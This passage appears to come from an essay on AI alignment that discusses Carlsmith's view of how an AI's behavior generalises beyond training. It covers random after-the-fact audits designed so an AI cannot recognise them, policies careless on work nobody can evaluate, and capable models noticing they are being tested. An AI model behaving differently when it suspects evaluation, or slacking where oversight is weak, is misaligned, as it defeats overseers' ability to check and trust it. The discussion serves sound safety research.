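Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about untested cases if developers can exclude deception. They could train an AI on some kinds of task, test it on others and learn from experience when good behavior carries over, as researchers already do with image classifiers. Those classifiers often work well enough on unfamiliar pictures, though they make some mistakes no person would. An AI likewise can be imperfect, as long as it follows instructions in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, or at least fails there in ways that are not catastrophic.

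The analogy makes it plausible that predictability could extend beyond the training tasks, but does not show how far. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with unfamiliar motives is harder to predict and that far more reliability is needed when a failure could be disastrous. The argument also depends on developers judging the AI's behavior accurately in the first step. A policy trained on people's mistaken expectations could fail there without any deception.

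System B as described earlier is worse at tasks that were missing from its training, but it is not deceptive, and a random audit can expose it. Auditors can also make an audit harder for an AI to recognize by choosing the tasks after the AI has finished them. If they draw 30 at random from last month's work, nothing in those tasks could have revealed the choice in advance. A policy could still be careless with kinds of work that it had learned nobody can evaluate. An audit of finished work also finds failures only after they have happened, which may be acceptable for a bad meeting summary but not for an attack on real people. Developers therefore have to study attacks in simulations, where a capable model may notice that it is being tested.
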